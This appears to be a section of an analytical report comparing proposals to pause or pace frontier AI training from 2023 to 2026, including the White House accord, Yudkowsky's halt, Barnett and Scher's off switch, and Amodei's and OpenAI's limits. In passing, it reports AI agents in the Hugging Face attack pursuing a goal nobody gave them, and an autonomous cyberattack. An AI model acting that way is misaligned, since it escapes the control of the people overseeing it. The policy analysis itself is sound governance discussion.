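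On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training advanced models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
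- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and sees that problems are fixed

Musk signed both the letter and, for xAI, the accord. The accord meets some of the letter's requests. It covers training as well as release and brings in outside auditors, which the letter proposed for its safety protocols. An auditor could have checked OpenAI's repairs before training resumed on 1 October.

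But none of the four layers specifies when a company should stop training. If an auditor reports that the controls are failing, the board's committee should have them repaired, but training may continue in the meantime. The accord also has no exit condition, because it imposes no pause. It calls for companies to assess their systems but leaves the default unchanged.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Its supporters disagreed about what it had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. By early December, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders had each proposed shared limits on development, but Congress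 had passed no new law to impose any.

### Voluntary halts and a compulsory one

The halts of 2026 show that a company in a race will sometimes stop voluntarily. Two leading laboratories did so, more than once, and one of them stopped without an accident prompting it. But the halts were short. OpenAI's lasted two weeks and 11 days, apart from the largest run, and Anthropic's lasted several weeks, with at least six more under way. Each company chose which work to stop and when to restart it.

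The pauses also happened in unusual conditions. The hacks had frightened the public and some of the companies' own staff, and legislators were discussing new rules. Nolan points out that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, so each had a strong interest in looking responsible without falling behind. A pause in March 2023 would have brought fewer of these benefits. Companies may not stop as readily once investors and voters have moved on.

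The summer halts did little to reassure competitors. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic did the same. A laboratory cannot stop in response to a rival's pause it does not know about, though learning of the pause afterwards may make it more willing to trust the rival next time.

At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a pause coordinated with rivals, though agreement looked difficult, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). He had written in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until there was such coordination, ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a non-profit on AI standards, called the summer halts a good first step. But he told Nolan that the industry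 needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", which was much the same as what the institute had asked for in 2023.

The failure of the voluntary pause does not mean that a compulsory one would fail, since a penalty changes what each company gains by racing. No government has imposed a pause on AI training, so the record contains no evidence about how many developers would obey one, how many would train in secret or move abroad, or what China would do.

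The successes of 2026 do not show that a moratorium would work either. OpenAI shut down much of its training within days and restarted it piece by piece, so a large laboratory could at least technically follow an order to stop. But OpenAI wanted to find its own faults, while an inspector would have to find faults or hidden training runs in a company that might not want to help. The nearest precedent is the American rules on dangerous pathogens, which Epstein suspected missed most of the research they were meant to cover.

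## Other calls to halt or slow AI, 2023 to 2026, and the conditions they set

Some later appeals went further than the Future of Life Institute's letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt in the same month as the letter. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) described what a moratorium lasting decades might involve. That October, the institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at nearly every cognitive task.

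In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for a slower pace rather than a halt. More than a thousand employees signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote two essays, and OpenAI proposed shared limits.

| Appeal | What it would stop | What would end the stop | Who must prove safety | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, and probably finished safety protocols | Developers | Laboratories, then governments |
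| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs | A solution to the alignment problem | Anyone who wants to resume | Governments, by force if necessary |
| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | Dangerous AI development and use | Justified confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Anyone who wants to resume | The US, the UN Security Council or a group of states |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Anyone who wants to build it | Nobody named |
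| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Does not apply | Nobody | The US would support an international effort |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026: thresholds | Training or deploying models whose safety lags behind their abilities | Matching gains in safety | Developers | Government or licensed testers |
| Amodei's proposed law: waiting period | Using a new model to improve the next one | 60 to 90 days | Nobody | Government |
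| OpenAI, November 2026 | Going past each capability threshold | A demonstration of sufficient safeguards | Developers | Nobody named |

### Yudkowsky's indefinite halt

Yudkowsky's article appeared in Time magazine on 29 March 2023 under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He thought a six-month pause would be better than none and respected the people who had signed the letter. He did not sign it because he thought it understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it".

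The letter warned of "human-competitive" systems, but Yudkowsky was more worried about what would happen once AI became smarter than people. He expected that if anyone built such a system under anything like the conditions at the time, everyone on Earth would die. He thought that making it safe could take 30 years or more, at least 60 times as long as the proposed six-month pause. He also thought that people could not learn by trial and error, because the first serious mistake would kill them.

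He wanted governments to stop all large training runs, including those of their own armed forces. They would cap the computing power allowed for training and lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved. Lowering it addresses the main weakness of a fixed cap, which is that better algorithms can produce more capable systems with the same computing power. He allowed one possible exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet.

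The precaution Yudkowsky proposed in the article is much stronger than the letter's in duration, scope and, above all, enforcement. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He accepted that this would carry some risk of nuclear war.

Yudkowsky's proposal is therefore an extreme case of what Sunstein objected to, because the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. The proposal is consistent if carrying on would probably lead to extinction, as he believed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could support a long halt but still refuse to bomb a nuclear power to maintain it.

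### A ban without a clock

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Mike Mullen, formerly the most senior officer in the American armed forces.

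The statement sets no fixed period, so the ban could not expire after six months, and a laboratory would gain nothing by waiting. If scientists never agreed, the ban would be permanent. This removes the letter's worst ambiguity and makes the statement stronger than the letter on duration.

The superintelligence statement has a weaker trigger, because nobody had built a superintelligence. A company could have started training a model well above GPT-4 immediately without violating it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the signatories were not asking for a pause in all AI research, and that people did not need superintelligence to cure cancer or build self-driving cars. The narrower ban also reduces the loss from delay, since people would keep the benefits of AI short of superintelligence.

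But a line set as far ahead as superintelligence has the usual drawback of a capability trigger, because a developer might discover only afterwards that it had crossed the line. The letter's line at GPT-4 was probably too low, but at least it was below the dangerous systems its signatories had in mind. A workable ban on superintelligence would need an earlier warning line, perhaps a level of ability at which training had to stop for inspection.

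The letter criticized "unelected tech leaders" but did not explain who would decide that training could restart. The 2025 statement sensibly divides that decision between scientists, who would judge whether people could build superintelligence safely, and the public, who would judge whether to build it, since even a perfectly controllable system might put most people out of work.

It is less clear how anyone would measure public support. People Matters cites a 2025 NBC News poll in which 44 per cent of Americans thought AI would make their lives better and 42 per cent thought it would make them worse. The question was about AI in general, but a nearly even split is hardly strong support. The signatories also didn't specify whether "public" meant Americans or the whole world, or whether a vote in a legislature would be enough. According to People Matters, Aguirre hoped for international cooperation,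 perhaps modelled on treaties on nuclear weapons or biological research, and wanted the statement to give people "social permission" to discuss the subject. Many who signed the 2023 letter were also partly trying to start a conversation.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, from September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". This is much narrower than a halt to training, but more definite than the 2023 letter's request that governments step in if a pause could not be "enacted quickly".

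### Building the switch first

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions. It distinguishes a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI, from an "Off Switch", the legal and technical machinery needed to impose one. They acknowledge that there was not enough political will for a halt in 2025, so they mainly ask governments to build the switch and keep the option of a halt open.

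They do not fix a trigger for pressing the switch. They list the timing as a difficult research question, since a false alarm would be expensive and a late decision might be useless. They expect a halt to have up to three stages: an emergency response, a short-term pause of months or years, and a moratorium for as long as necessary, which they think could be decades or even centuries.

If the United States had a large enough lead, it could stop its own developers first and use the time to negotiate a wider agreement. Otherwise China would have to stop at the same time. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, which suggests that negotiators would have little time. Even without needing China's agreement, the American government took more than three years to replace its 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding with a policy.

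Barnett and Scher would let governments lift the moratorium once people had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. This is close to the letter's wording, but the condition is narrower because it does not require the effects to be positive. It would still be very hard to meet. Barnett and Scher write that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems, and they expect it to discover others.

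A halt on these terms might mean giving up advanced AI for a generation, a much greater loss than a six-month pause would cause. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among its drawbacks. To reduce these drawbacks, they would allow narrow systems for biology and medicine, and permit more uses as understanding improved. They also consider letting one secure international project continue under close monitoring. Their plan is stronger than the letter in duration and scope, since it could cover the use of existing models as well as training, but its exceptions make it milder in that respect.

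Support for a global moratorium has also spread beyond AI researchers. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports a call directed at frontier AI. *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), from the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, dates the call to around early October 2026. IFEX is an international network that defends free expression. A global moratorium demands more than the letter's opening request, which was for the laboratories to stop voluntarily.

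### Tools for slowing down

The employees' statement came out on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted over 1,200 names the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. Amodei, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed. Nobody who ran OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic in 2023 was among the prominent signatories of that year's letter.

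The employees worried that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that people could slow it down if they wanted to, but they did not ask anyone to slow down.

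This is a far weaker precaution than the letter on every dimension. It has no trigger or exit condition, it puts no burden of proof on developers, and training continues by default. It is closest to the weak precaution of the Rio principle. But it addresses a practical gap in the letter, which called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. People who disagree about whether to halt can still agree to build the means of halting, which is also why Barnett and Scher put the switch first. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), from the same month, also calls for verification and evaluations to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

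Some signatories added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which Anthropic's delay in November would partly contradict. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge would help if the companies are in an assurance game. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only if it were international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

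### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI's abilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown a group of AI agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same fault could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

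He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Amodei thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because there was little to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone much or to act coherently in the world, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models a "gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

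This is an argument about whether people would learn anything by waiting, and the earlier formula shows how much the answer matters. Suppose a year's delay does 2 units of harm and a harmful system would do 99. If a year of research has only a one in a hundred chance of exposing or repairing a fault, developers should go ahead once they are more than 33 per cent confident that the next system is safe. If the chance is one in two, they need to be about 96 per cent confident.

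Amodei may be too hard on the letter, since the laboratories could have used six months in 2023 to work on security and testing procedures, even if they learned nothing deep about alignment. If extra time has become as valuable as he says, the case for a full stop is also stronger in 2026 than it was in 2023, yet he rejects one. He explained in November that a pause would be infeasible, that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great and that he thinks people can build it safely.

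The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended the letter's six months, doubts the last of these reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small.

The November essay outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

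- companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally
- the government or licensed outsiders would test models, with power to block training as well as release
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies
- companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one
- capability thresholds would block training or deployment of a model without matching gains in safety

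The testing and threshold rules are closer to the letter than Amodei's rejection of a pause suggests. At a threshold, training would stop by default, the developer would have to show enough progress on safety, and someone outside the company could refuse permission. None of the laws passed since 2023 goes that far. The proposal is weaker than the letter because training would continue below the thresholds and "matching gains" is a less demanding standard than safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Its enforcement would be stronger, since the letter called for government action only if the companies failed to act.

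The waiting period lasts a fixed number of days, and nothing has to be proved for it to end. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the law, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During those days Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work.

A wait of w days need not delay the next model by w days, because researchers can carry on with the old model in the meantime. Let s be how many times faster the research goes with the new model. If the next model takes longer than w days to build, the researchers do w days of work at the old speed, which would have taken w/s days with the new model:

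Delay to the next model = w − w/s = w(1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays its successor by 7 days and a 90-day wait by 45. If it makes research ten times faster, the delays are about 13 and 81 days. The delay is therefore small while AI helps little with research, and grows as AI helps more. The rule also limits how many times a year one model can help build the next, to at most 26 with a 14-day wait and four to six with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

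The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, but after reading the second he thought 85 was more accurate. He thinks the driver needs to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that dangerous AI is six generations away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then gain at most 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days at most 360 to 540.

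His criticism of the 14 days is fair. The fog analogy is a less complete argument for stopping, because a driver who stops is no safer when setting off again unless the fog has lifted. But Häggström can reasonably use it against Amodei, who believes that a year or two of research would lift much of the fog.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that they would rather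 never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

They gave a reason for limits that the letter does not give. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their view that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, proving that a system has good goals would not be enough. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

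Like the letter, this puts the burden of proof on developers and makes stopping the default at each threshold. OpenAI had taken a similar position on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's stated aspiration was for these documents to become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

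But a threshold needs a number to stop anyone, and Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it or what would happen if one did not. For measurement it favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which misses the same things as pretraining loss. Faisal adds that OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

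Downes (2026), a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the demand for safeguards but a reasonable criticism of limits that "evolve", since companies could raise them whenever they came close to reaching them. It is also odd that the post leaves out governments, since in September OpenAI had wanted them to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop".

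AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting risk directly and having independent assessors enforce the limit. Its example is a rule that companies must incur less than 1 per cent existential risk a month. A number makes the rule easier to judge, but this one is far too high to count as safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A single company that stayed just under the limit could run a risk of about 11 per cent in a year (1 − 0.99¹²) and 45 per cent in five years.

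The Future of Life Institute did not think slowing down was enough. After world leaders discussed superintelligence at the United Nations in September, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed calls for pacing but argued that the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

### Who benefits, and who decides

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of self-interest in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought was damaging start-ups.

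Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. His proposed federal law would likewise cover only companies at or near the frontier. This is a good answer for small start-ups, but a company about to catch up with Anthropic would become subject to the new rules just as it became a serious competitor.

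A rule can help Anthropic and still reduce the danger, so the accusation does not settle whether the rules are good. The waiting period would most hinder whichever company had the model most useful for research. Senior people at rival companies also signed the employees' statement, so it does not look like a plot by one firm. It could still suit all the leading companies, so legislators have good reason to take advice from people who do not work for those companies.

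Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei's industry should not design its own regulation. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines.

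The other difficulty is pay. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's engineers, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If investors in Anthropic pay evaluators as much as engineers, the evaluators are hardly independent. Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

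Karpf was writing about the September essay, and the November outline addresses part of his objection. It would make evaluators compulsory and give government or licensed testers the power to block training. Evaluators could still be tempted to move to better-paid jobs. Governments could require them to wait several years before joining a company they had inspected. They could also fund inspections through a fee on the companies, so that no company chose or directly paid its own inspectors.

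Other critics think that no slowdown will happen, whoever designs it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that there was "zero chance" of one and that Elon Musk would never slow down. OpenAI's halts and Anthropic's delay show that "zero" was wrong for individual companies. Karpf reports that Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, though approving of a slowdown is much easier than taking part in one.

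### Would a halt need a surveillance state?

At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to finished models and spend the pause making them more secure. He had once preferred narrow technical rules, but said the companies had blocked them for years.

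His proposal is similar in scope to the letter's but would last much longer. On the same panel, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

This is exaggerated for a short ban. Barnett and Scher point out that frontier training needs a great many specialised chips. Governments would therefore have to watch large data centres and chip sales, but not what ordinary people do on their laptops.

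Hodak's warning becomes more serious as a ban gets longer. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips in 2026 would take about 460 in 2029. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of ordinary data centres. Progress might slow if nobody could experiment on large models, but Barnett and Scher still ask how governments could restrict the publication of new algorithms and check that experts were not doing forbidden research. Such controls would extend well beyond chips to what scientists may write and whom they may work for.

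Barnett and Scher reply that a treaty binding every country equally is harder to abuse than a race that leaves one government in control of the most powerful AI. That is plausible, but they still give a halt a medium risk of locking in a harmful regime, which is lower than for a national race to superintelligence but no lower than for continuing with light regulation. The press freedom groups behind the 2026 moratorium call evidently do not think this danger rules out a halt. They would be well placed to demand limits on monitoring before any treaty took effect, such as confining inspections to chips and data centres and requiring legislatures to renew monitoring powers every few years.
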